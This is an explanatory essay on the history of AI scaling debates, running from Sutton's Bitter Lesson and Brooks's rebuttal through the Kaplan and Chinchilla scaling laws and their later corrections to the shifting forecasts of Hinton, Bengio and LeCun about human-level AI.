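Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had already argued in 2018 that deep learning needed more built-in structure. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He doubted that anyone had managed without human knowledge, and thought people were supplying as much ingenuity as ever, but in places where Sutton did not count it.

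Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, the type behind AlexNet. Its designers use their knowledge of images to make it apply the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a cat in any corner without learning about each corner separately. Brooks thought that making a network learn to do this itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also had to choose a suitable network and training procedure for most new problems.

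Sutton had mentioned convolution as something modern networks still build in. The best defence of his view is that convolution builds in very little knowledge and applies to every kind of object, whereas a program that looks for cylinders is useful only for objects that contain them. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that even convolution was optional by training transformers on images without it. These networks did worse than convolutional ones after training on smaller datasets and slightly better after training on very large ones, as Sutton would have expected.

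Brooks made a stronger argument about data. He described a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge colour under different lighting. If developers fixed the problem by collecting and labelling many more images, he wrote, they would be building the knowledge in through the labels. Pretraining on text has since removed most of the labelling, but people wrote the text. Ng's account of how developers now choose, clean and generate data for one skill after another is also close to what Brooks described.

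He also objected that a network needs millions of examples where a person may need only a handful, and that only very large companies could pay for the computing, which he did not think was a sustainable way to make further progress. So far the companies have kept paying, and progress has continued. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the model for every user, so the cost of each use can be low even when the total is enormous. Brooks was right that universities would fall behind, and OpenAI's analysis recommended more public funding for academic research for this reason. Machines also still need more examples than people do. One partial answer is that a child's brain starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

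Brooks challenged Sutton's premise about cheap computation by citing reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Performance per dollar for AI chips has not slowed in that way. It grows 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, though unevenly. It was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

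His point about electricity has held up better. Chips no longer become more efficient as automatically as they did before 2006. He contrasted the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers used with the brain's 20. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while its electrical capacity grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. By these figures, computing power per watt nearly doubled, but most of the growth came from using more electricity.

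Brooks expected chipmakers to save power by building chips for particular networks, which would mean new hardware for every new problem. This worry now looks misplaced because developers came to use similar networks for text, images and sound. Most of these networks' running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can run nearly all of them.

### Which methods win, and whether compute suffices

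Sutton claimed that general methods able to use more compute eventually beat methods that depend on built-in knowledge. Brooks took this as the broader claim that more computation always wins. The claim that scaling existing methods is enough to reach general intelligence is also stronger than Sutton's. Someone could accept all of his historical examples and still think that no existing method will get there.

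Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned the game through a reinforcement-learning technique that Sutton had developed, and it reached the level of the best human players. Sutton regards AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, but he adds that AlphaGo's designers found a new way of doing the search, which a larger computer alone would not have produced.

Sutton put the point more directly in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that AI does need "fancy algorithms", but ones that will scale with computation. So the lesson does not settle the attribution claim either. The transformer's success supports Sutton, because it is a general method that makes good use of compute, but anyone dividing up the credit for progress would count it as an algorithmic advance. Sutton's 2019 essay also did not say how much a general method gains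 from a given increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues supplied a formula for language models in 2020.

### Sutton's case against language models

When Sutton wrote his essay, language models were not yet the centre of the field. In April 2025, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the next large advance would require a different approach from language models. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. They praised language models for their generality but thought that imitating people could not take a system far beyond people. They said that in mathematics, programming and science, developers had used, or would soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that existing data did not contain theorems nobody had yet proved.

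Silver and Sutton proposed that AI systems should generate their own data by acting and observing what happens. Such data improves as the system does, because a stronger system reaches situations that a weaker one never does. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

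They wanted to replace human judgement in the rewards too. When a person rates a model's cake recipe by reading it, the model can only learn to write recipes that look good to that person. If the reward depends on whether people enjoyed the cake, the model might learn to make a better cake than the rater could have imagined. They similarly argued that a model trained to reason like the people of a thousand years ago would have explained physical events in terms of gods, and would have needed contact with the world to learn otherwise.

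Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a strong enough foundation for these breakthroughs, so theirs is not a case against scale. But the condition about algorithms is a demanding one. Earlier systems that learned from experience had mastered games and simulators, where the goal is precise, but not open-ended problems in the real world.

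Sutton was more critical in September 2025. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that a language model learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what will happen. He said that it has no goal in the world, so it has no way to check whether what it said was right. It also does not change when something unexpected happens, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. Patel answered that predicting the next token is a prediction, and that training corrects the model when it is wrong. Sutton considered this beside the point because the correction comes from text prepared in advance, not from the consequences of the model's actions.

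Patel also pointed out that many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models. This is a strong reply to Sutton, because language models replaced the linguistic rules of older software with a general learning procedure, a great deal of compute and as much text as developers could find. Sutton partly agreed. He said that language models were clearly a way of using massive computation, that their skill with language had surprised him, and that the general methods of search and learning had "totally won". But he also said they were a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, which reminded him of the losing approach of building knowledge in. Adding more human knowledge improves them and feels good, he said, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

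Sutton seems to have changed what he counts as building in knowledge. In 2019 he cited deep learning for speech as a success of the bitter lesson and mentioned its huge training sets with approval, although people had transcribed those recordings. By that standard, language models would also count as a success. In 2025 he also counted knowledge that reaches a system through its data, which is close to the objection Brooks had made against him.

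The wider standard is defensible, because human text can run out just as hand-written rules can. But it doesn't follow that a language model is a bad place to start. Sutton conceded that researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people become locked into their first approach. AlphaProof is a difficult case for his view, since it began with human proofs. So are the language models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, after developers had trained them further with reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world.

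By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast he called language models a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, and estimated that the skilful use of language makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He called synthetic data "a big mistake". He and Javed argued that the world is far more complex than any simulation of it, and that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator by hand.

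Javed also said he had no objection to pretraining or post-training, only to the fact that models stop learning once people start using them. Continued learning is difficult because updating a network on one new example tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Cursor gets around this by collecting data from many users and updating its models in large batches, but that does not help someone who wants to teach a model something only they need. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most barely change when a new example arrives, and continually adding randomly initialised units for the network to try out. Javed doubts that developers could add this to an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, with an algorithm that learns how to keep learning.

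## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss of language models falls along a simple curve as models, datasets and compute grow. OpenAI relied on this curve when it built GPT-3. The curve also became the main evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that scaling simple general learning methods is enough to reach general intelligence, though a trend in loss cannot establish that.

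### Kaplan's laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, and the smallest dataset had 22 million tokens. They also varied the depth and width of the networks and the number of tokens processed in each training step (the batch size). They found three laws, one for each resource when the other two are plentiful:

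L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for model size,

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for data,

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute, with C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

These are power laws, which means that each doubling of an input lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5 per cent, and doubling the compute lowers it by a little over 3 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. The returns are small but were steady, and the compute law held over eight orders of magnitude.

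The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports Sutton's view that design details matter less than scale, but only among transformers. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use less than twice as much text. Model size should grow faster because large models learn more from each token, so a large model that stops training early can beat a small one that trains until it stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may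 be more important than big data". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because in their formulas for loss the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size, so extra data lowers the loss faster.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that its laws would have to fail eventually. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, but a power law keeps falling towards it. The laws would also contradict each other before then. If developers followed the paper's advice, data would grow so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves crossed at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten, which the paper described as many orders of magnitude away. This corresponded to about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute. Two years later, Chinchilla's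 training run came within a factor of 1.5 of that.

### GPT-3 as a test

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models, from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-3, each trained on 300 billion tokens. This was a good test of the compute law, which Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to much smaller models. The loss continued to follow a power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

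Brown and colleagues also wanted to know whether a lower loss would make the model more useful. They gave it a task by putting an instruction and perhaps a few dozen solved examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Learning a task this way is called in-context learning. They had expected this ability to improve with scale, and the average score across 42 benchmarks did rise steadily with model size. Larger models also gained more from the examples.

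Results on individual tasks were much less regular, and nobody could have predicted them from the loss curve. The model with 13 billion parameters could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and got other kinds of arithmetic problem right less than 10 per cent of the time. The full GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80 per cent of the time. It probably hadn't memorised the answers, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test turned up in a search of its training data. But it scored no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the models could reverse the letters of a word.

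Opinions of GPT-3 differed. Critics of scaling had argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward, citing LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where doubling the size of the model had recently added only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 points without examples and by 18 points with them. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), researchers who met to discuss the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling, and several expected the trend to continue. But *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, says the usual first reaction was disappointment at moderate gains from such an expensive model.

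### Chinchilla's law

By 2022 several laboratories had built models larger than GPT-3, but most had trained them on about the same amount of text, roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that these models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

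They estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At every budget the loss formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

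E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a limited amount of text.

The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size, where Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, and the results suggested about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², and the best model size for a given compute budget is √(C/120). For GPT-3's budget of about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives a model with 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with more than three times as many parameters on less than a third as much text.

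DeepMind tested this result by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. The table applies the formula to Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), first with the published constants and then with the corrected ones discussed below.

| Model and constants | Floor | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
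|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, corrected | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

With the published constants, cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by 0.031, but the extra text lowers it by 0.088. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

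Chinchilla's seemingly small advantage of about 0.06 came with a substantial gain on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year later. Some of the gain may have come from slight changes to the training procedure rather than from the new balance, and DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at large scale. In a smaller experiment, at 10²¹ FLOP, a model of the size that DeepMind recommended also beat one of the size implied by OpenAI's law.

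DeepMind's new law made scaling look harder because it called for more training text. For a hundredfold increase in compute, OpenAI had recommended about 3.5 times as much text, while DeepMind recommended ten times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and they concluded that developers needed to focus more on collecting large, high-quality datasets.

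The 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. If many people will use a model, it can be worth making it smaller and training it for longer. For example, the open model Trinity Large was trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, or about 43 per parameter when all parameters are counted.

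### Corrections to both papers

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought OpenAI had favored large models too strongly partly because of how it set the learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually reduce it as training goes on. OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every model, so the learning rate was still high partway through. Results taken at that point made short runs look worse than they should have.

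Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first copied OpenAI's set-up and found an exponent of about 0.84 for model size, close to the 0.88 that OpenAI had measured before making an adjustment. When they counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which OpenAI had left out, the exponent fell to 0.71. OpenAI had also started every run with a long warm-up, in which the learning rate gradually rises, and small models needed extra text to complete it. A shorter warm-up brought the exponent down to 0.60. Matching the later fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, lowered it only to 0.57, so DeepMind's explanation accounted for little of the discrepancy. The exponent reached 0.50, in line with DeepMind's result,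 when Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and other settings for each model size, without lowering the learning rate after the warm-up.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same answer with less computation. When OpenAI counted a model's parameters, it left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These make up a large share of a small model but almost none of a large one. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, left out the embeddings and simulated models of the sizes OpenAI had studied. They got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. So OpenAI's result held for small models when embeddings weren't counted, and the mistake was to apply it to models a hundred times larger.

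DeepMind's formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph. The formula fitted these results badly. One reason was rounding: DeepMind had shortened the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers on the original paper confirmed this. The corrected formula is

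L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The correction resolves a contradiction in the original paper between its formula and the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Compute is best divided when moving a little from model size to data doesn't change the loss, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, which implies that DeepMind should have used even more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, both products are about 0.028, which is consistent with DeepMind's ratio. The correction also halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage in loss over Gopher, from about 0.06 to 0.03. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would have a loss of 1.95, slightly better than Chinchilla's.

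DeepMind had also reported far too narrow a range for the third method's exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that the range should have been more than forty times wider, though this did not affect the main finding that parameters and data should grow together. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used.

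Predictions far outside the measured range still depend on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which model size and data interact, as they did in one of OpenAI's equations. In a long extrapolation from one selection of training runs, its error was about a sixth as large as that of DeepMind's formula. With a fuller selection, the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

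### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts the loss of a model trained by a particular method on a particular kind of text. Within the range researchers have tested, the predictions are accurate enough for a developer to choose the size of an expensive model before training it.

The law also quantifies diminishing returns. Under the corrected formula, with the best balance of model size and data, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks as C^−0.178, where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute closes about a third of the gap. Closing half of it takes about 50 times as much, which developers would reach in about two and a half years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and they can find enough text.

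Researchers infer the floor from the way the curve bends rather than measuring it directly, and the correction raised their estimate from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla's estimated room for improvement therefore fell from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of more than a third, although nobody had trained a new model. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a floor in their formula. They thought it was much lower than any loss they had reached, and conjectured that the point where their two curves crossed, at a loss of about 1.7, might give a rough estimate of it.

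A scaling law also doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tries to project GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models, and warns that such projections cannot be taken directly from the scaling laws. One reason is that the loss is an average over every token. Learning to add three-digit numbers helps a model predict only the few tokens that follow a sum, so a new ability may barely change the average. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point by analogy with an economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

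They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws hold. Without one, it is hard to know when to trust the laws.

### The scaling hypothesis

Dario Amodei, who in 2018 had helped measure the growth of training compute, also worked on Kaplan's paper and on GPT-3. He later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would put the memo in 2018. Either way, the memo came before the scaling laws, and he said it was not about language models in particular.

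The hypothesis covers more than compute, despite its title. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei still believes that seven things matter, including compute, the amount of data, its quality and range, and how long the model trains. Chinchilla is therefore consistent with his view, which already included data.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise what people now call "scaling laws, or the scaling hypothesis". The two are different claims. A scaling law is a measured relationship between compute and loss, and it could be accurate even if scaling never produced general intelligence.

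The writer Gwern Branwen gave the hypothesis its best-known statement in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that intelligence is nothing more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Branwen had expected the gains from scaling to tail off by about 100 billion parameters and was surprised when GPT-3 showed no sign of this. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 had also needed only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, so there seemed to be plenty of room to scale further.

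Branwen also tried to explain why larger models would become more intelligent instead of just memorising more. In this account, a large network contains a huge number of smaller models, which compete to predict the data. Those that memorise examples learn fastest and predict best at first. But the internet contains too many sums for a network to memorise without becoming enormous. With enough data, the simplest way to predict the answers is to learn how to add. If the data contains thousands of different kinds of problem, the simplest solution may be a general way of learning new tasks, which is how Branwen interprets GPT-3's use of examples in its prompt.

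This explanation fits the sudden improvement in arithmetic between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. But Branwen offered it as a suggestion while researchers were still debating the question, and it gives no way to calculate how much data a particular ability needs. Branwen asks in the essay how anyone could predict what will emerge and when, but doesn't offer an answer.

It also says that recent progress was less than halfway to the lowest possible loss. That was a reasonable reading of OpenAI's laws, but Chinchilla's formula leaves much less room for improvement. It predicts a loss of about 2.0 for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of text, and the lowest possible loss is 1.69 or 1.82, depending on the estimate. Further scaling could lower the loss by only about 0.2 or 0.3. This isn't a strong objection to the hypothesis, because a model may learn most of the difficult reasoning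 during that last reduction, though we can't tell from the size of the gap whether it will.

### From falling loss to general intelligence

The argument that scaling language models will lead to AGI needs four steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. To reach a low enough loss, a model must acquire the abilities that people used in writing the text, such as arithmetic, planning and understanding other people.
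3. Together, these abilities amount to general intelligence.
4. Developers can afford the compute, and find the data, to reach the necessary loss.

Scaling laws support the first step, at least within a few orders of magnitude of the models already tested. They help with the fourth step because they can be used to estimate how much compute a given loss requires, but they cannot be used to determine which loss is necessary.

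The scaling laws do not establish the second step, from lower loss to new abilities. GPT-3 was the best evidence for it in 2020, because it could do arithmetic and learn from examples although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. This showed that lower loss can bring new abilities, but not that every important ability arrives this way, or that each arrives before reducing the loss further becomes too expensive.

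The third step depends on the definition of AGI, and it is hard to defend under a definition that requires continued learning, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues use.

*larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay on the same argument, also assumes that the loss will keep falling. Its writer expected people to make wonderful things with larger models, but didn't think the models would be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would be of little use. That prediction looks wrong now that language models have reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the essay was about models trained only to predict text, and the medal-winning models had also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

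Reinforcement learning makes the first step less certain too. In the 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that no scaling law for it was publicly known, whereas three years earlier anyone could have looked up how the loss fell with pretraining compute. When he asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis now was, Amodei replied that it was the same one he had held since 2017.

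## 2022 to 2024: which pioneers changed their minds after large language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, soon cut their estimates of the time to human-level AI from decades or more to between 5 and 20 years. LeCun concluded that language models would never reach human-level AI. Gary Marcus, who had long criticised deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), saw no reason to change his mind.

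### Hinton on brains and digital networks

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023, as he left Google, that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Later that year, TIME reported Yoshua Bengio's new estimate that AI would outperform people at all tasks in 5 to 20 years.

Hinton's change of mind had as much to do with brains as with computers. He had assumed that artificial networks were weak imitations of the brain, and told Lazarus, of the Spectator, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed "brains were better".

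One reason he gave for doubting this was how much knowledge the new models held for their size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion, according to Fortune (2023). Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. At a conference that week he said a thousand times, according to Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton suggested that if a network can hold that much more in a hundredth of the connections, it may have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain.

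This comparison leaves out how much the model has read. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to pretrain a modern language model. An algorithm could therefore be better than the brain's at packing in knowledge but worse at learning from a few examples.

Hinton's other reason was that digital networks can share what they learn. A developer can run many copies of one network, give each copy different data, and combine the changes to their parameters, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People have to explain things to each other, and Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on the 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 13,000 years. This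 argument is stronger than the first, although it applies mainly to training, since most models stop learning once people start using them.

Compute matters a good deal in the sharing argument, because a developer needs many machines to exploit sharing. But Hinton did not claim that scaling alone would be enough. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper warning that convolutional networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", as Marcus noted in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). In 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", but that this would first take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. His change of mind in 2023 was about the learning procedure that developers already had.

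His forecast has hardly moved since. His 2023 range of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043, and in April 2025 he gave a range of 4 to 19 years for superintelligent AI, which means 2029 to 2044. PPC Land presented the 2025 forecast as a significant acceleration, although both ends of the range are a year later.

One of Hinton's earlier forecasts is a reason for caution about the dates. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an article in the magazine Nautilus, that deep learning had not yet replaced a single radiologist. Stanford's chest X-ray algorithm did match radiologists on most conditions, so Hinton was more accurate about deep learning's ability to read medical images than about whether it would replace radiologists.

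### Bengio on reasoning

Bengio had worked for almost a decade on giving neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, and had argued in his papers that existing networks lacked some of the necessary ingredients. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and, because it seemed so distant, imagined it would probably be quite different from current systems.

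When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and found incoherent responses that seemed to confirm his view. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then made clear progress on reasoning, though Bengio thought its design probably hadn't changed fundamentally. He attributed the improvement to more compute, longer training, and more or better data. That explanation credits one step of progress largely to scaling, and it weakened his own case that reasoning needed new methods. He was partly guessing, however, because OpenAI had published very little about how it built GPT-4.

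Bengio still did not accept that scaling alone would be enough. For over two years he had been developing a new approach to training large networks, which he thought might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He shortened his timeline to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, partly because he hoped this approach would work.

He told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be, because both men were reacting to the same few systems.

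Before 2028, only the early arrival of such a system could prove either range wrong. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Bengio saw a range of possible outcomes, from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unseen limits. He also thought existing AI could transform economies without a major scientific breakthrough.

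### LeCun's argument against predicting text

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Bengio wrote that LeCun had revised his estimate too. LeCun nevertheless rejects the claim that scaling language models will be sufficient. In a lecture in April 2026 he called the idea that they would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Put together, the lecture and his interview with Gamble give this argument:

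1. A child learns from far more than text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. Two eyes therefore deliver 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to pretrain a large language model.
2. Much of human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a model cannot get it from text.
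3. To act intelligently, a system must be able to predict the results of its actions. For this it needs a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state.
4. A system with a world model can plan, by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal.
5. A language model only produces one token after another, so it has no world model to search. LeCun calls long chains of reasoning "a very, very inefficient way" of making up for this.

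The first step is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what she saw the second before, while people condense what they write. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence, though they learn much about the physical world through touch and hearing. Developers also now train leading models on images and video.

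The last step doesn't follow from the others. A model can better predict the next sentence of a story about a dropped glass if it represents what usually happens to dropped glasses. Training on text could therefore produce a partial world model, and only experiments can show how good it is. And if chains of reasoning are merely inefficient, more compute may partly make up for that.

### The proposed alternative, and how LeCun's claims have fared

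LeCun has worked on learning world models from video for over 15 years. He says he essentially failed for the first ten because he was training networks to predict every pixel. If someone balances a pen on end and lets go, we can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, so no network can reliably get every pixel right.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns each scene into an abstract representation, a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable details, and then predicts the representation of what comes next. For the pen, it would need to predict only that it ends up lying down. Designers have to stop the network from leaving out too much, because a representation that never changes is easy to predict but useless for planning.

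In late 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build such systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reports in Fortune that within a month he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. By the time of the lecture the company had raised over $1 billion. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that, at a talk in Paris, he advised researchers not to work on language models.

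One of LeCun's most specific predictions failed quickly. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed no text explained this. By 2023, OpenAI's models were correctly answering what happens to the object.

Generating images has also worked better than LeCun's early failures suggested it would. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces interactive worlds frame by frame as a user moves through them. He could still be right that this approach spends a lot of computation on details that don't matter for planning.

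LeCun now makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he says reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. That exception has become a large one, since agents now finish long programming jobs. One explanation for their success is that a programming agent doesn't always have to predict what a change will do. It can make the change, run the program and undo the change if it fails. The operator of a chemical plant can't work that way, so success in programming doesn't show that language models could run the plant, though it does count against his broader remark to Gamble that they will never manage everyday tasks that involve planning.

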